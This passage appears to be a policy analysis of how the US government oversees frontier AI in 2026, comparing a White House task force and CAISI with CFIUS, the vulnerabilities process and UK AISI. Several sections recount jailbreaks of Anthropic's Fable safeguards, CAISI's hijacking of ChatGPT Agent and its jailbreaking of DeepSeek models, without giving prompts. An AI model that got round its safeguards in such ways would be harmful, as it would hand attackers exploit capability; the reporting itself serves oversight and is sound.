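The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026 cites unnamed people who argue that bringing CAISI closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. CAISI could use the money, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics in the same report fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Both sides may be right, because a president who gives the testers more attention also has more reason to care what they publish. The argument about funding is weaker than the one about prominence, because Congress sets CAISI's budget and Trump announced the task force without a budget.

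An older argument concerns legal authority. In October 2024, Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first White House, attacked the original AI Safety Institute in a National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He wrote that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it, and that the Biden administration had diverted $10 million from a fund for upgrading government technology. He also thought the big AI companies wanted Congress to make the institute permanent so that they could choose their own regulator. Winfree was right that no statute established the institute, but he was wrong about the money, because the March 2024 spending agreement had set aside up to $10 million for it.

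Winfree's argument helps the case for a committee, though he did not propose one. Cabinet members need no new statute to meet and advise the president, and they bring powers Congress has already granted their departments. The same argument would count against the task force if it tried to do more than coordinate and advise, because Congress did not create it either.

### The Committee on Foreign Investment

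The United States already has a powerful committee of this kind, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies that might endanger national security. Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and Congress wrote it into law in 2007. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other members include the heads of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and Energy. Like the AI task force, it relies on intelligence and on the powers of many departments, and the president makes the hardest decisions.

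The statute gives CFIUS 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If CFIUS sends the case to the president, he has 15 days to announce a decision. Companies can restart the timetable by withdrawing a deal and filing it again, so difficult cases often take longer. CFIUS must also certify its completed cases to Congress and publish a version of its annual report.

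The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat analysis of each deal but has no vote and, by statute, no other policy role on the committee. Congress thus separated assessing a threat from deciding what to do about it. Trump did the opposite for AI when he made the same official, Jay Clayton, chairman of the task force.

A lawsuit by a wind farm company forced CFIUS to become more open. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training range. Barack Obama blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and Ralls sued because it had never seen the evidence. In July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for the company. According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), the government owed Ralls notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it.

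The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but the judges found that it did not bar a constitutional claim about the procedure behind that decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*. When the case went back to the lower court, officials handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. CFIUS had apparently withheld much that it could have shown the company from the start.

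JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* points out that the government may still withhold classified evidence, and that Ralls had a property right to defend only because it had already completed the purchase. Most buyers go to CFIUS before they do that. An AI developer owns its model from the start, so it would probably have a good claim to the same treatment if officials used some legal power to take the model off the market. Its claim would be weak for the voluntary tests, which take nothing from it. Either way, the evidence would go to the company, and the public might never see it.

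A good procedure doesn't keep politics out either. In January 2025 Joe Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel after CFIUS failed to agree on a recommendation. Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June, with conditions that gave the government a special share in the company. A supporter of Kagan's argument could answer that two elected presidents made openly political decisions and that voters knew whom to hold responsible. The case is more troubling if CFIUS is supposed to establish facts about security, because those facts had presumably changed little in five months.

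### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency discovers a software flaw unknown to its maker, it can report the flaw so the maker can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. Officials make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The rules were secret for years, until a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act led to the release of a redacted version. In May 2017, attackers used a stolen NSA hacking tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations. The White House published a full charter for the process that November.

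The charter names the agencies on the review board, including Homeland Security, Commerce, the CIA and the Pentagon, and requires them to consider how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence the flaw would yield. An agency that disagrees with a proposal has five working days to say so, and specialists then have about a week to try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.

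Outsiders still cannot check the decisions. A 2019 law requires yearly reports to Congress with a few unclassified figures, and the first figures to become public showed that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many they had kept. The NSA runs the secretariat, although it is among the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret. Agreements with foreign partners or private sellers keep some flaws out of the process. Even so, the charter shows that a government can publish the members, criteria and timetable of a highly secret committee without revealing its secrets.

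AI is about to make this committee busier, since models can now find software flaws in large numbers. The Gold Eagle initiative grew out of the plan for a clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409, and the White House described it as a "force multiplier" for government and industry, according to S&P Global. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* predicted that the NSA and other agencies would control the flaws and decide whether and when anyone fixed them. That goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary and aims to get flaws patched. But the order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so a company cannot tell from it whether the NSA may keep secret a flaw that the company reports to the clearinghouse.

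### Which safeguards the AI arrangements have

| Safeguard | CFIUS | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Testing under Order 14409 | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | White House policy; statute requires reports | Executive order | Presidential announcement and a charter |
| Public criteria | Yes | Yes | No: the benchmarks are classified | None announced |
| Time limit for each decision | Yes | Yes | No: only a limit on access before release to partners | No: only 120 days for its work as a whole |
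| Reports to Congress | Yes | Yes | None required | None announced |
| Company's access to evidence | Unclassified evidence | None | At the agencies' discretion | None announced |

The two AI arrangements have named members and some deadlines but few of the other safeguards, partly because they are newer. CFIUS worked for more than 30 years before Congress gave it a full statute, and the White House kept the rules on software flaws secret until a lawsuit and a disaster forced it to disclose them. The task force also needs some safeguards less than CFIUS does, as long as it cannot block anything. That reasoning doesn't apply to the NSA's tests, because officials already use them to label particular companies' products. The NSA could publish the kinds of harm it considers and a deadline for its answer without revealing any test questions.

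### The missing cybersecurity agency

A committee can coordinate only the agencies it includes. The day after Trump announced the task force, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that officials were still leaving CISA out of public discussions of the group. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.

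CISA had lost its influence well before October. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. CISA did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, though other agencies did. Its acting director joined the first White House calls about such models but had little influence, and an industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Companies no longer knew whom to call there with information about threats.

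Axios traced CISA's decline to Trump himself. A source familiar with his thinking said the agency's name reminds him of Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The White House proposed cutting up to $707 million from the agency's next budget, though its acting director has since announced plans to hire more than 300 people. This weakens the claim that closeness to the president brings influence and money, because an agency that depends on his favour can lose it over a grievance unrelated to its work.

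The objection has some answers. Executive Order 14409 still gives CISA a part in designing the tests and protecting civilian networks, and its acting director insisted in June that it was ready to lead on the order (Cybersecurity Dive). The task force can also draw on the National Cyber Director, who helps run one of its working groups, for advice on cybersecurity. Some of the experts Axios consulted doubted that CISA had protected infrastructure very well even before the cuts. The agency may also recover. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to run it, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for 19 November (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*).

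A warning about a dangerous model does little good unless it reaches the engineers at a water utility, and CISA is the federal agency responsible for working with them. Trump could add CISA to the task force with one decision, but a statute would make members' places more secure. Congress made the Secretary of Homeland Security a member of CFIUS by law, so a president who dislikes one of the department's agencies cannot leave the department out.

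### Speed and improvisation

Trump's handling of Executive Order 14409 shows what quick decisions can look like without a settled procedure. He was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, and the White House had already invited AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He rejected the draft a few hours before the planned signing. The lobbying firm BGR (2026), citing reports at the time, attributed the reversal to concerns raised by David Sacks. Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order in private. The main change was a shorter period of early access to models, though some in the industry had wanted to cut it further, to 14 days.

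The twelve-day delay did little harm, and a president is entitled to change his mind. But the drafters had presumably consulted the departments before 21 May, and one adviser's late objection was apparently enough to reopen the question. Nobody outside the White House knows what he argued or whether the NSA had a chance to reply. In an emergency, the same habit could make the decision depend on who reached the president last. The administration's decisions about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are a harder test, since they concerned particular products and there was less time.

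The task force risks something similar with its reporting system. Its leaders have not announced who will assess a laboratory's warning, which agencies must be told about it, or who decides if those agencies disagree. The charter on software flaws, a short public document, covers most of these points, and officials can still decide a case under it in two or three weeks. For AI, the time limits might have to be hours or days. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to write such a procedure, and it could do so without new powers from Congress.

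## How the administration decided on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026 senior officials made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release and kept one of them off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic published two accounts of the episode, reporters obtained the official letters, and a Commerce Department official later answered questions in Congress. The evidence for what officials said to one another comes mainly from reporters' anonymous sources.

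### Before the release

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. In April the company judged an early version, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how officials came to distrust this arrangement. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. The Washington Post, which they cite, reported that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when officials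 asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

The two sides had also quarrelled over military use. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they could not agree, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its models. Officials deny that this quarrel influenced what they did in June.

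### The warning and the order

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

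Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had raised the matter during a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. They also said he was worried about every company's frontier models. Axios's sources said at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

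The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to unnamed people quoted in Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday morning, Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss a response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with about half a dozen officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), citing unnamed officials, reported that he defended the safeguards and argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk of a broader jailbreak.

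The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much chance the company had to act. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks wrote publicly the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

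At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It used an export rule to require a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that when Amodei pointed out that the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

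Lutnick's legal basis was doubtful. He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Commerce often sends such letters about computer chips, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a letter that applied worldwide and to every foreigner. The department had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

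### The talks and the return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The unnamed official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic had wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and Anthropic had to make more. The heads of various agencies then approved the changes one by one.

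On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic make Mythos 5 available again to a list of approved organisations. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

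According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic went well beyond fixing that one bypass and promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, a large allocation of computing power, staff for joint research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It says that some of these promises continue earlier work, so they did not necessarily all result from the export controls, but it was negotiating while its best products were off the market.

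### Who took part

| Official | Reported part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Signed the letters; spoke to Amodei | The letters; an unnamed official says Trump directed him |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Took Jassy's warning; joined the calls; later pressed Commerce to help restore access | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff | Joined Friday's meeting; later pressed Commerce alongside Bessent | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |
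| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Joined the meeting, the calls and the technical talks | Unnamed sources |
| David Sacks, adviser | Defended the decision in public; his part in making it is unclear | His own post |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of export controls at Commerce | Joined some calls; explained the decision to Congress | Unnamed sources for the calls; public testimony |
| Chris Fall, head of CAISI | Heard a briefing on the model; held technical meetings | Press reports |

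Transformer attributed the decision to "a war of influence" among people close to the president. It reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council kept pushing for demands closer to Sacks's views, while Bessent and Wiles wanted the models back. Unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved and that Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. If these reports are right, nobody below the president was clearly in charge.

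CAISI's role is hard to establish because officials had stopped it from publishing its assessments that month. It seems to have tested the model days before the takedown, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. CAISI had more influence during the talks, when it and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repairs. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but this assessment makes the recall harder to understand. The public has only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

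Kessler gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. A committee's main advantage is supposed to be that it combines the knowledge of many departments, but officials skipped the established procedure for doing so.

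### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Cairncross's office and the White House science office made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed it with Sam Altman on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI began a limited preview and said publicly that the government had requested it. OpenAI added in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

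CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had approval, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days.

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two statements are legally consistent, because Fable needed a licence and GPT-5.6 did not. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Lutnick showed what he could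 do to a company that kept its model online.

### Testing the process

| Question | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a written standard beforehand? | No | No |
| Was there a record of evidence? | Yes, but the government did not publish it | Yes, but the government did not publish it |
| Was there a named decision-maker? | Lutnick, formally | No |
| Was there a way to appeal? | Only a licence application or a lawsuit | No; it was formally a request |
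| Did the government publish its reasons? | Not in the order; officials gave brief explanations later | No; OpenAI announced the request |

In June, officials had not yet set the cyber threshold that Executive Order 14409 required. An administration official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Companies could not tell from this rough standard how to measure their models or how good their safeguards had to be.

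Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. But it did not explain what had created that risk or what Anthropic had to do to remove it. Six days later, four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the controls, and the name of whoever could restore access. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

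The courts offered limited help. The export-control statute exempts the department from most of the usual review of agency decisions, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Lutnick had no authority to issue the order. A lawsuit would also have been slow for a company that was losing customers every day.

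In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it might be worse than an open one. He argues that a licensing agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasoning, allow appeals and stay within its statute. He does not favour such an agency, because he expects it would be captured or politicised. He wants Congress to set narrow rules that also limit the officials.

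Kessler's testimony supports the charge of disguised licensing because it suggests that the tests are hardly voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, Kessler, who controls exports, answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Londoño is less persuasive on two other points. He writes that the government's justification rested on verbal evidence, but Anthropic's statement says only that the evidence shared with the company was verbal. Officials treated Anthropic unfairly by withholding the details, but they also had Amazon's findings and the NSA's review. He also concludes that companies that refuse the tests will face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with government testers before the release and lost its models anyway, so the lesson for other companies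 is that passing a test may not protect them.

### Was the worry justified?

Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and Fable differed from it only in its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that if those safeguards were easy to break, Fable could pose a risk that would justify intervention in other industries. Officials acted about a day after Jassy's warning, and the step was reversible. Waiting could have done much more harm if attackers had gained the full abilities of Mythos. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

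The administration's case is weakest on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic chose both the tests and the expert, so neither is independent. But the NSA's reported finding concerned only whether someone could get round the guardrails, and no official has published evidence that Amazon's method unlocked abilities that other models lacked.

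A short pause to investigate was defensible. Keeping Fable offline until 30 June is harder to defend on the published evidence, because trying the same prompts on other models does not take long, and Anthropic had already done some of this by the night of the takedown. The delay also deprived legitimate users of a tool for finding and repairing flaws.

### What an open expert agency could have changed

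CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a defence policy group, proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for such reports. They would reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models, and rate its severity by four measures:

- how many kinds of forbidden request it unlocks;
- whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent;
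- how dangerous the results are compared with what people can already get;
- how many people could obtain or repeat it.

Officials would match their response to the rating, from a repair to a complete withdrawal. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first and third measures, and a repair would probably have been enough. An open agency could also have given Anthropic a written finding to answer and published a summary that left out the prompts. OpenAI would then have known what its safeguards had to withstand.

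But better experts would not have prevented the alarm. Government testers had examined the safeguards before release, and Amazon still found a way around them. A civilian agency might not have known about the suspected Chinese access either.

An agency without legal power could not have taken Fable off the market either. If Sacks's account is right, Amodei had already rejected a request from some of the most powerful people in the government, and he had no obligation to obey CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would not change that, but Anthropic's own plan would let the government block a release. A statute would need an emergency procedure to cover a case like this one, because officials had about a day between the warning and their decision. Congress could let the agency suspend a model for a few days if it showed the company its evidence. The order would lapse unless the agency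 justified an extension. This procedure would have permitted the pause on 12 June, but officials would have had to justify continuing it for most of the 18 days that followed.

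## Which arrangement gets and uses technical expertise

An agency that had to justify suspending a model within days would need a copy of the model, engineers who could test it, and officials who took the results seriously. A government may have some of these without the others. It may hire excellent engineers but the companies won't show them anything, or it may get every model early but ignore what its testers find.

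The most useful comparison is between CAISI and UK AISI. Both date from November 2023 and test the same few companies' products under voluntary agreements.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
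| Top of the normal pay range for technical staff | $195,200, with exceptions for some senior people | About £145,000, or $193,000 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Voluntary agreements with the main developers |
| Publication | Evaluations of named models until June 2026 | Research and some test results, still appearing |
| Flaws credited in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several in each |
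| Place in government | Inside NIST, in the Commerce Department | In the Prime Minister's office since July 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

### Money, staff and pay

Published estimates put UK AISI's funding at about six to ten times CAISI's. Transformer gives almost six times, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives about eight, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives roughly ten. They differ mainly in what they count as CAISI's funding. The AI Security Institute gives its own funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. If CAISI has $15 million, including half of its two-year loan, the ratio is 5.9. If it has only the $10 million from Congress, the ratio is between eight and nine, depending on the exchange rate, and the Federation seems to have rounded that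 up. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so eight to nine is probably the better guide to CAISI's position now.

The gap is even larger relative to the size of the two governments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group, calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. It estimated that one technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, before any spending on computing power. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

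Pay explains less of the difference. UK AISI's job advertisements have offered technical staff up to about £145,000, close to the normal ceiling for a senior American civil servant in Washington, and CAISI can exceed that ceiling for a few people. Both pay far less than a frontier company. Yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and it has priority access to a large supply of computing power. A young researcher who takes a pay cut to work there gets good colleagues and the equipment to do the job.

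CAISI has attracted strong people too. Transformer's summer article describes its technical talent as among the best in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, as its head of AI safety. CAISI has since lost staff, but the evidence suggests that it could hire good researchers and never had the money to hire many.

Money also affects how reliable a test is. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap evaluations can understate a model's cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent may fail to break into a network when the tester pays for an hour of computing but succeed with a week. According to IFP, testers also have to try different software set-ups around a model to find the one that brings out its full ability, then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning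 to see whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. An office that cannot afford this work may clear a dangerous model, believing it is safe.

### What the two offices have produced

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the science department that housed it until July. In December 2025 the institute published a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on how quickly models were improving in fields such as cyber, chemistry and biology. Several other national institutes now use its free testing software, Inspect, as do independent evaluators, some of them American.

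The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Because anyone can download open models, the gap gives officials a rough idea of how little time they would gain by holding back a closed model with strong hacking skills.

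CAISI published less, but its work was good. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Using a common jailbreak, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The administration stopped such publications in June 2026. The stop may not have been complete, because the website veda.ng mentions a July note by CAISI and UK AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

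The contrast is sharpest in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This is decent evidence that UK AISI was the more productive tester in 2026, but companies write the cards and choose whom to credit. CAISI may also have reported flaws that nobody wanted to publish, particularly if they involved classified matters.

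The results were not always so one-sided. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and use a computer for its user. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. So a staff of a few dozen can do first-rate work, but it can examine fewer models at once than a larger one and loses more when someone leaves.

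### Access to the models

Testers often need more than the product customers get. For example, they may want a version of the model without safeguards, to learn what an attacker could do after breaking them. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand such a version. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, and the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

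An institute that relies on goodwill for access to models can lose that access, as UK AISI did in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that the policy applied to the companies "because they're American". Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days.

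For those 17 days, UK AISI, the world's leading government tester, was waiting for another government's permission, though it was as skilled as before. The episode favours the executive committee on one point, because political power over the companies got the White House something that a good scientific reputation could not get for the British. An American expert agency would start with some of the same advantage, since the companies are under American law and Congress could require them to hand over their models. A British statute would be harder to enforce against a company willing to keep a new model out of Britain.

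### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Before release, companies fix many of the flaws that UK AISI finds, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). They have their own reasons to do so, because a flaw does them less harm if a tester finds it privately than if a criminal finds it. Politicians may be less willing to listen when a finding is inconvenient.

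On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to build their next models. He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it. The transcript, in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, includes its warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which the institute described as highly uncertain. Burnham then set out four principles for international talks:

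- people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong;
- developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts, perhaps placed inside the laboratories, must be able to check developers' work;
- governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while they reduce its risks.

The letter was not the only cause, since Burnham also mentioned talks with the laboratories and with other leaders. The principles also don't yet bind anyone. But a technical office got an alarming judgement to the head of government within a day, and the public could read it by the following afternoon. In Washington that summer, CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision to withdraw Mythos and Fable.

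UK AISI also works through less visible channels. Transformer says it contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Until the end of September its technology chief, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she was leaving both full-time posts for personal reasons. An office can lose much of its influence when someone in that position leaves, so it is mildly reassuring that the November letter still reached Burnham so quickly.

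### What Britain's record says about independence

UK AISI, which supporters of an independent agency often cite, is weak evidence for legal independence because it has hardly any. It was a directorate of the science department until Burnham's new government broke the department up. Under the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a taskforce on using AI for growth. An earlier plan would have made the institute an arm's-length body with £240 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*. The institute did most of its admired work without that independence.

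UK AISI's success is better evidence for the value of money, early hiring and steady support from successive prime ministers. If anything, it supports the argument that overseers benefit from being close to the head of government. But CISA's decline under Trump shows how much that benefit depends on the leader, and nobody has yet shown that CAISI gained money or authority from its informal reports to the White House. Legal independence might matter most to an agency that the head of government dislikes, and UK AISI has never been in that position.

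### Why people invest in expertise

A good engineer hired to oversee AI still has to spend years learning things that are useful mainly in that job, such as how to run classified tests or which official can get a warning to the banks. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled an official's choice whether to acquire this kind of expertise.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature wants good policy but doesn't know which measures will work. An official can find out with some effort, but the knowledge is of little use elsewhere. The legislature decides how much discretion to give officials. Zealots, who care about policy, will do the work if they expect to stay and to use what they learn. Discretion gives slackers no reason to learn anything, because they don't care about policy. A legislature can therefore get expertise by offering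 secure jobs and real influence, but the experts will have policy views of their own. Gailmard and Patty concluded that these incentives rule out "neutral competence", the ideal of a skilled official with no preferences about policy.

The following numbers are an invented illustration of the part about job security. Suppose that a skill brings an official a benefit *b* in each later year that the post survives, and that the post has a chance *s* of surviving each year. The chance that it lasts one more year is *s*, two years *s*², and so on. The expected value of the skill is

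*b*(*s* + *s*² + *s*³ + …) = *b*·*s*/(1 − *s*).

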